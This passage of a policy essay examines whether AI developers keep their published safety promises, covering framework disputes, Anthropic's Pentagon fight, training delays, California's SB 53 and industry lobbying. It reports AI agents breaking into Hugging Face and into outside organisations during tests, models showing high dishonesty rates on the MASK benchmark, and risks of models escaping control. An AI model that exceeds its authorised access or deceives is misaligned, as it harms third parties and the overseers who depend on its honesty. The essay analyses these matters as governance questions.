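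The allegation against Google is weaker. On 12 February 2026 the company released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional evaluations and that these had confirmed the update was safe.

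The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, which would mean that users had access to an unannounced model for seven days. The timing supports her inference but does not prove it. This uncertainty matters little because the promise concerned performance, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whether it comes from a new model or from more reasoning time. If Google ran the additional evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate but failed to show the public that it had.

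The clearest breach was xAI's, because its promise contained a number. By the Seoul deadline of February 2025, xAI had published only a draft framework full of placeholders. The complete version followed in August, six months late. The new framework, as quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, made a model's release conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model's statements contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

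xAI (2025) dated that framework 20 August. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the documentation for a new coding model, has a date of 26 August. According to Gallagher, the model scored 71.9% on MASK, far above the limit. The company's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model intended for coding. Gallagher objects that a coding model that acts through software tools arguably carries a greater risk of loss of control. The next model she mentions, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. She calls this an honesty rate, but since she places it just below the limit, she must mean dishonesty. A score so close to the line could be a coincidence, or xAI could have trained the model until it passed.

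The limit was a poor rule in any case. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, so exceeding the limit may have done little harm. That makes xAI's conduct a worse sign for the value of promises, because the company chose both the test and the lenient limit, then exceeded the limit within a week when it could have changed the rule first.

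All three companies said that their promise did not cover the case, which is one of the excuses that Snyder and Borghard list for leaders who want to back down from a threat. No company claimed the right to break its promise. The promises therefore had some influence, since the companies felt they needed an excuse, but did not delay any of the three releases.

### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic gave up business to keep a promise in its dispute with the Pentagon. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack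 targets without a human, and that AI surveillance threatened privacy.

Negotiations failed in February 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation more often used for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The department made the designation formal in March. Military contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in their work for the department.

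Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company under a law that defines a supply chain risk as an adversary who might sabotage or subvert government systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled against it by two votes to one under the other law, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a technology works (PJ Media, *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

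ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task in the middle of an operation. The ruling does not stop other parts of the federal government from using Claude, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

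Anthropic's earlier promise to keep the two limits explains its refusal of the Pentagon better than an incident, legal exposure or a share sale does. The company had not just had an embarrassing accident, and the law gave it a reason to give way. A company planning to sell shares would normally avoid a public fight with the government, although defiance may have appealed to some customers and recruits. But Anthropic's leaders may have believed in the limits, in which case they would have refused even if they had never published them. The public quarrel makes it hard to separate the effect of the promise from that of belief, because once Hegseth had attacked the company, everyone would have noticed a retreat.

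In the same month that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it removed the commitment to pause from its scaling policy. It may have treated the two promises differently because keeping its limits on use threatened its business less than a pause would have. Gallagher puts the company's annual revenue at the time at nearly $20 billion, so the contract was worth about 1% of that, even if it had all been paid in one year. The designation did further damage by driving away military contractors, but a pause lasting years could have destroyed the company's position. The limits on use were also simple to keep, because Anthropic only had to continue refusing.

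The appeals court has made a similar promise riskier for other developers. A company that publicly rules out certain military uses and enforces this in its software may lose all its defence work, including work unrelated to those uses. The safest course for a developer that wants military contracts is therefore to promise no such limits.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026. On 28 September it also stopped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

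An earlier promise could explain this restraint. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised not to release High models until it had sufficiently reduced their risks. If a model reaches Critical, the level above High, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, so this clause had already applied to an actual model.

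But the same framework was in force in February, when OpenAI read it narrowly enough to go ahead with GPT-5.3-Codex. Since then, the models had become more capable and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's stated worry about GPT-6.1 Astra was unauthorised behaviour, the kind of problem that had just caused it trouble. The incidents therefore seem to explain the change in OpenAI's conduct better than the promise does. The promise may have helped by giving the researchers who objected an agreed standard to cite, though only internal records could show whether they cited it.

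OpenAI's legal exposure was also growing. Two weeks before it shelved the model, the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking California law with GPT-6 Astra, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. This gave OpenAI good reason to avoid another accident. Shelving a finished model is an expensive way to impress investors because it gives up sales, although a reputation for recklessness could also deter them.

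Restraint that follows an accident is hard for others to rely on. Anthropic also slowed some work that summer. Adler, who now helps run the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the public needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls. If-then commitments were supposed to supply that predictability and spare companies from having to learn by experience, as a company does when it stops only after its models have broken into another firm.

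### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next leading model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training begins. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

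Amodei called the delay a precaution and said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company had postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

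A six-week delay is a meaningful sacrifice if, as Amodei says, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay, because Anthropic had not published its training schedule and the public has to take its word that the run would otherwise have started in November. Large projects also run late for ordinary reasons, and a company could present a late start as caution. The METR employees inside Anthropic may be able to compare the announcement with earlier plans.

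Critics had suspected that Anthropic's talk of slowing down was advertising. By mid-September, Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for its share sale, according to Outlook India. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "a marketing ploy" ahead of the sale as one reading of the essay Amodei published that month, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about the pace of AI but not enough to delay the sale. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that letting outsiders watch was the only thing Anthropic had agreed to do alone.

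The timing of the delay counts against the simplest form of the advertising theory. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. A company that wanted only to attract buyers would have had no reason to slow down once they had paid. However, the sale probably made the delay easier to afford. In the reputation model, the $81 billion reduced D, the loss from acting carefully. The sale can therefore help explain why Anthropic slowed down in November, even if it was not the motive.

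No published rule clearly required the delay. In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promises a delay only in narrow circumstances, and although it had activated part of the policy that month, Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step to a higher standard. The September essay may have mattered more. After saying publicly that the industry must slow down, Amodei would have looked foolish if his own company had started its next big training run on schedule. If so, an audience cost worked as Fearon's theory predicts, and it favored caution.

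The summer's incidents also seem relevant, although Amodei said that none of them had prompted the delay. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. An event can change what a company's leaders consider safe without directly triggering a decision four months later. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. thezvi notes that circumstances also sometimes force the company's decisions in ways that are not obvious. Both the mission and such circumstances probably contributed to the delay.

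When the company abandoned its promise to pause in February, critics could reasonably expect that it would not pause. Nine months later it slowed down alone for six weeks, though no promise required it to. This suggests that written commitments can be a poor guide to conduct, since a company may do more than it promised as well as less. The delay does not vindicate the February decision, because it was far shorter than the pauses that the old policy might have required, and nobody could have counted on it in advance.

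### When a promise becomes law

California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, turns part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The companies decide most of what the framework contains, but they must then follow it and must not make misleading statements about whether they have.

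| | Voluntary framework | Framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The developer | The developer |
| Who can change them | The developer | The developer |
| Who can act on a breach | Critics, customers and staff | The same people, plus the state's attorney general |
| Who decides what unclear wording means | In practice, the developer | Ultimately, a court |
| Penalty for a breach | Lost trust | Lost trust, plus up to $1 million per violation |

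A court's power to interpret the framework may matter more than the fine. When OpenAI said in February that its own wording was ambiguous, its critics could only disagree in public. Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court to decide what the framework required, and a company could then no longer settle the question with a note in a safety report. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

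Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum fine with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation, which is 730,000 times as large. Even if the state were certain to detect a breach and impose the maximum, the fine alone would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company, and delaying a major model by a single day could easily cost more. A court's finding of a breach would do more damage, because it could frighten customers, encourage lawsuits and give legislators a reason to pass a stricter law.

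A second allegation against OpenAI shows how the law applies to a much less burdensome promise. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier required certain safeguards.

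OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, OpenAI's safety reports for these models did not mention the tiers. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. If each release counts as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, pointed out that the companies choose the rules themselves and only have to follow them.

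OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, for which OpenAI published a detailed assessment. It does not justify the missing assessment of loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated that danger at Hugging Face.

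If the allegation is correct, the omission looks like decoupling, since assigning a tier and reporting it takes little work, and leaving it out invited a legal complaint. But a high tier for loss of control would have required safeguards, so OpenAI might also have had a reason to avoid assigning any tier.

The Federal Trade Commission can also enforce a promise, because federal law lets it act against companies that deceive consumers. It has long used this power against firms that broke their own privacy policies, and it could bring the same kind of case against a developer that advertises a safety practice and does not follow it. Such cases could also cover voluntary documents that SB 53 does not, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, so the commission's investigation could matter a good deal if it examines what developers have said about safety.

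Such a case would be hard to win against a careful company. The commission has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. Investigators can check a factual statement such as "We test every model before release," but not a statement such as "We aim to develop AI responsibly." The commission also generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order about future conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

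Outside inspectors are similarly limited when no authority can penalize a developer for ignoring them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. SB 53 provides for penalties but not for an inspector. Combining it with an arrangement like Anthropic's agreement with METR, which has an inspector but no penalty, would probably achieve more than strengthening either one alone.

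### Whether enforcement makes developers promise less

Gallagher argues that the threat of punishment has already led Anthropic to promise less by writing a vague framework for California, and she expects other companies to do the same.

This argument partly conflicts with her complaint that the fine is trivial. A company that could easily afford $1 million would not rewrite its promises to avoid paying it. Both claims can hold only if companies fear something else, such as a public finding that they broke the law or the lawsuits that might follow. That fear is plausible, especially for a company about to sell shares, whose new investors could sue if they thought it had misled them about safety. But in that case a larger fine could make the problem worse, because companies would have even more reason to promise little.

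OpenAI's compliance framework is evidence against the simple version of the claim. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as separate categories, so in this respect OpenAI promised more in the legal document than in the voluntary one. This may be because the European Union's code of practice tells its signatories to assess the same four categories that the compliance framework covers, and a company cannot comply if it leaves one out.

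SB 53 seems to have made xAI more punctual. The company missed its voluntary deadline from Seoul by six months, but xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which states that it complies with SB 53, is dated 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. The two deadlines were for much the same document, though the comparison is not entirely fair because xAI already had a framework to adapt by the second deadline.

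Companies also weaken promises that no law enforces, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Comparing frameworks from before and after SB 53 could therefore overstate the law's effect, because some of the changes might have happened without it.

So far, enforcement seems to have led developers to separate their legal and voluntary commitments more than to simply weaken them. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for the regulator and another for their engineers. This lets a company experiment in the voluntary document without legal risk, which has some value while the science is immature. But the public can easily confuse the two, and a company can cite the stricter document in a speech and the looser one in court. California could reduce this problem by requiring companies to explain every difference between their legal frameworks and their other published safety policies.

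### The promises that nobody hears about

These episodes are a badly skewed sample of what developers do. Watchdogs look for breaches, and developers announce their restraint because it brings them credit. Neither has much reason to report that a team kept a promise by running a tedious test or delaying a launch by three days.

The same public record could therefore come from two very different companies. Suppose that each faces 100 decisions in a year where keeping a promise is a burden. One keeps its word 95 times and the other only 50. If watchdogs discover four breaches at each company, and each company publicises two sacrifices, outsiders will see four breaches and two acts of restraint in both cases. They could not tell that one company had broken ten times as many promises as the other. (These numbers are invented.)

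Disclosure skews the sample further, as it does in the audits. Critics could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published both the rule and a note explaining why the rule did not apply. They would have had no basis for challenging a developer that had a vaguer rule or left out the note.

Developers could keep a register of every occasion when a clause in their safety framework might apply, recording the date, the evidence, the decision and the reasons before anyone knew how the decision would turn out. Embedded evaluators could check the entries against internal messages and publish the totals without revealing trade secrets. Even a year of these records from two or three developers would show how often promises change decisions that the public never hears about.

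## What developers that promised safety then lobbied for

Large American AI developers have not usually supported laws that would require what they had promised, although a developer that intends to keep a safety promise has a reason to want its rivals bound by it too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the first major American bill on severe AI risks, and OpenAI began a major push for binding national rules only in September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic has supported more safety laws than the others, but it has also tried to limit the powers some of those laws would give a government.

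### Early calls for regulation

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. They also argued that preventing anyone from building superintelligence would be risky and might require a global surveillance regime.

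OpenAI was more cautious about rules for the products it already sold. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which Time obtained and reported on in June 2023, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as its GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then took the remark back within days. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the licences were for future models and the European rules would have covered current ones, but a company gives up little by supporting strict rules for models that nobody has built.

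Under California's SB 1047, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but all three opposed the bill that summer. OpenAI argued in a letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the federal government should make such rules instead of the states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

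Anthropic had signed the same Seoul commitments and took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators removed, among other things, the state's power to punish a company for its safety practices before they had caused harm. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. The changes gave developers more freedom to design their own precautions, as Anthropic was already doing under its scaling policy. Amodei has since explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. This argument was reasonable at the time, though it also suited Anthropic's interests.

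### State laws and federal preemption

After the veto, state legislators turned to transparency rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, the law on safety frameworks, in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had already signed both, so its proposal would have let it comply largely through existing arrangements.

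OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law, so their support does not show what they thought of the original. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, and Amodei counts the California, New York and Illinois laws among those that Anthropic helped to pass.

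Meanwhile, the industry and the Trump administration were seeking federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, Google asked the government to preempt state laws on the most advanced models, and OpenAI proposed relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily cooperated with federal officials. OpenAI's proposal is an unusually clear example of the substitution hypothesis, because it would have given companies fewer binding rules in return for voluntary cooperation.

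Anthropic opposed the most sweeping attempt to preempt state AI laws, a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in Trump's 2025 budget bill. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*, and asked for a national law requiring leading developers to disclose their safety policies. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Supporters then tried to add preemption to a defence bill but withdrew it after public opposition. That December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

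Supporters of preemption complain about a patchwork of state rules. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills in a single year. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* replies that states enacted only 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025, and that just 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. The complaint still has some basis. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by lockestep1776, points out that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours. A company covered by both can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline, which is a nuisance but hardly a barrier to developing AI.

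By the summer of 2026, the sponsors of preemption were offering more in return. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating how companies build AI systems for three years. It would also require large developers to admit licensed auditors every six months and expose them to penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two also introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which became the standard of comparison for later proposals.

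### OpenAI's change of position and the White House accord

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that AI's growing role in developing AI required "more than voluntary commitments". *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that OpenAI also backed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse. The company said the recent jump in AI capabilities had made it reconsider.

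The four bills would have required little from OpenAI's model developers. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising independent evaluators but does not oblige developers to hire any, as Diario TI explains in *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of auditors but until 2029 does not restrict who may carry out the audits it covers. Of the other two bills, one placed duties on companies that make synthetic DNA and the other on operators of companion chatbots. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day OpenAI announced its support, so the endorsement came too late to help them through the legislature. OpenAI's call for federal rules was more significant, but the company did not name a federal bill it would support.

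Twenty days later, six companies signed the White House accord. It is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Trump called it "almost a constitution" and praised the industry's self-policing. He had recently written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so he seems to have wanted the accord instead of a law. David Robinson, who had just resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the companies' commitments to the Biden administration had included specific guidelines for tests and reports, which the accord lacks.

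A signature on the accord is weak evidence of what a company wanted from Congress, because signing required almost nothing new and refusing would have snubbed a president whose administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. OpenAI had asked for a law before it signed, and Anthropic was circulating a bill within 17 days. When the Associated Press asked about the accord, Google and Meta pointed to their own testing, standards and governance. Their replies were short, but they are closer to the substitution hypothesis than anything OpenAI or Anthropic said that month.

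### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's bill became public because Politico obtained a copy. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP story. The draft would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish safety frameworks and reports, protect whistleblowers, and admit independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Anthropic based it on the June framework, whose rules covered only developers of very large models that each year earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research, as Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

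Anthropic has pitched a draft bill that would limit when the federal government can halt an AI model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays Politico's account. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own. The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents.

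Disclosure and incident reporting are the core of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Whether the draft broke that promise depends on whether it was strong enough to count as such a law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials little power to write further rules and made an emergency shutdown harder. He also saw improvements, including better access for auditors, but thought new bills should go further than FRONTIER because political support for safety had grown. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*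 that Anthropic worried more that the government might enforce rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

Anthropic had reason for that fear. The Pentagon had cut ties with it in February, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company with that experience would want a judge to review any order to stop. The public might want that review too, because an official who could halt any model at will could use that power to punish a company that had refused a favour. Bullock makes a similar allowance for people who distrust the executive branch.

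Other provisions are harder to defend on public-interest grounds. Anthropic's June proposal called for an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, but the October draft would let companies pay their auditors directly, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The June proposal also allowed 15 days for reporting serious incidents, as California does. A federal law that kept that deadline and overrode New York's RAISE Act would give developers five times as long to report as the act allows.

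Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft was an early translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices. He said any preemption should be "scalpel-like", and that Anthropic would revise that part to make clearer that states kept an important role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators. The danger threshold came from California law, he said, and it was probably time to reconsider it. He defended the need for a judge and mentioned additions made after the summer's incidents, including a duty to report when a model breaks out of containment and gets into outside systems. That duty would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, although such an incident would fall well below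 the threshold for stopping a model.

Critics used Anthropic's earlier statements about state authority against it, and the company conceded more on preemption, where those statements were clearest, than on judicial review, where it had promised nothing so specific. This looks like a small case of the rhetorical entrapment that Schimmelfennig described.

### The demands of 30 November

Six weeks later, Amodei took a firmer position on preemption. In his essay of 30 November, quoted by thezvi, he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also opposed any weakening of companies' legal liability for harm caused by their carelessness. The words "primarily" and "in most areas" leave room for some preemption, but Anthropic would find it hard to circulate the October text again without contradicting its chief executive.

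Amodei also asked Congress to require risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Government agencies or licensed evaluators would test models, and outside inspectors would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to develop the next ones, a rule meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can control. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* adds that he wanted the government to be able to halt development of a model too powerful to contain.

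The waiting period is the best evidence in the record that Anthropic will ask for rules stricter than its own practice. Anthropic announced the same day that it would voluntarily try a 14-day wait, while the law Amodei wants would require a wait four to six times as long.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman, who in 2023 had warned of the risks of trying to stop superintelligence, wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future.

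The two companies disagreed about who should enforce the limits. Amodei wanted a law, while OpenAI relied on standards that developers would agree among themselves and gave governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In September OpenAI had called voluntary commitments insufficient, so its proposal was either a retreat from that position or a temporary measure until Congress acted.

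OpenAI wanted to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and it promised to publish its own figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is difficult to compare between developers. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI argues for shared limits because it paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were being equally careful. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described this as a "real competitive cost". In the reputation model, this is D, the loss from keeping a promise, which a common rule would reduce for everyone.

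### The record by developer

| Developer | Promise or stated position | Bill or rule | Position taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | License the most powerful models (2023) | EU AI Act | Argued that general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves | Paper for EU officials, 2022 |
| OpenAI | Seoul commitments | SB 1047 | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Letter to Wiener, 2024 |
| OpenAI | Seoul commitments | State AI laws | Sought relief in return for voluntary cooperation | White House submission, 2025 |
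| OpenAI | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | Asked that other agreements count as compliance | Letter to Newsom, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Voluntary commitments are not enough | Federal law; SB 813 and three other state bills | Supported | The Business Times |
| Anthropic | Scaling policy; Seoul commitments | SB 1047 | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave qualified approval | Letters of July and August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Developers should disclose their safety practices | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Supported | Amodei |
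| Anthropic | Developers should disclose their safety practices | Ten-year ban on state rules | Opposed | Semafor |
| Anthropic | States keep authority unless federal law is strong | Its own draft bill | Would override some state rules | Business Today |
| Anthropic | Slow the frontier | Federal law | Asked for a 60-to-90-day wait and power to halt development | The Business Times |
| Google | Seoul commitments | SB 1047 | Opposed | Letter, 2024 |
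| Google | Seoul commitments | State laws on advanced models | Asked for federal preemption | White House submission, 2025 |
| Meta | Seoul commitments | SB 1047 | Opposed | Letter, 2024 |
| Meta | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | Refused to sign | Public statement, 2025 |

(All four companies also signed the White House accord of September 2026.)

The table shows only what companies said in documents that became public, which is a small part of lobbying. If Politico had not obtained Anthropic's draft, the public record in October 2026 would have contained only the company's June statement in favour of state authority. Google and Meta may have made similar private requests that nobody leaked. Two trade associations that receive money from Google, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, also opposed SB 1047.

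### Political money

Federal lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent but not which positions it took. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Anthropic then spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Not all of its lobbying concerns safety; in California it spent at least $90,000 in a year lobbying for policies favourable to building data centres.

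Election spending has been much larger and easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. It supported a single national policy in place of state rules, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

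OpenAI supported the final RAISE Act while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against the law's author. Brockman gave his own money, so this does not prove that OpenAI was insincere. But a count of the company's official positions would miss what may have been the most important political act by any of its leaders. A legislator considering a similar bill in another state would have noticed the campaign.

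In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Spending that much made the company's support for regulation more credible than a letter would have. But the gift also bought Anthropic influence over which safeguards those candidates would pursue.

Meta put $65 million into politics ahead of the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz took the withdrawal as a sign that opposing AI regulation had become less attractive, though Meta may have had other reasons.

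### Explaining the positions

By August 2024, only Anthropic among the four Seoul signatories in the table had said anything favourable about SB 1047. If promises made developers more willing to accept laws, companies that made the same promise should have moved in the same direction, so something other than the shared promise must explain the difference. Anthropic's stronger scaling policy might be the reason, but so might the beliefs that led its founders to write it, which is the selection problem again.

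Anthropic's positions are the most consistent with its promises. It supported disclosure laws while its policy was about disclosure and internal safeguards, and it asked for binding tests in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in made that request popular. Amodei attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding security flaws convinced him that the risks had arrived. The October draft fits this history less well, because it gave up state rules without a clearly stronger federal rule to replace them.

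Several proposals would have turned a developer's own arrangements into the legal standard. OpenAI's SB 53 letter was the plainest example, and its perplexity measure would do something similar for the whole industry. At Google, Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, has been working with his team on a standards body that companies and government would run jointly. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* objects that the companies would have too much influence over how such a body operated, and suggests that Amodei's September proposals may have been meant to pre-empt government regulation. His later call for a law with power to halt development counts against this.

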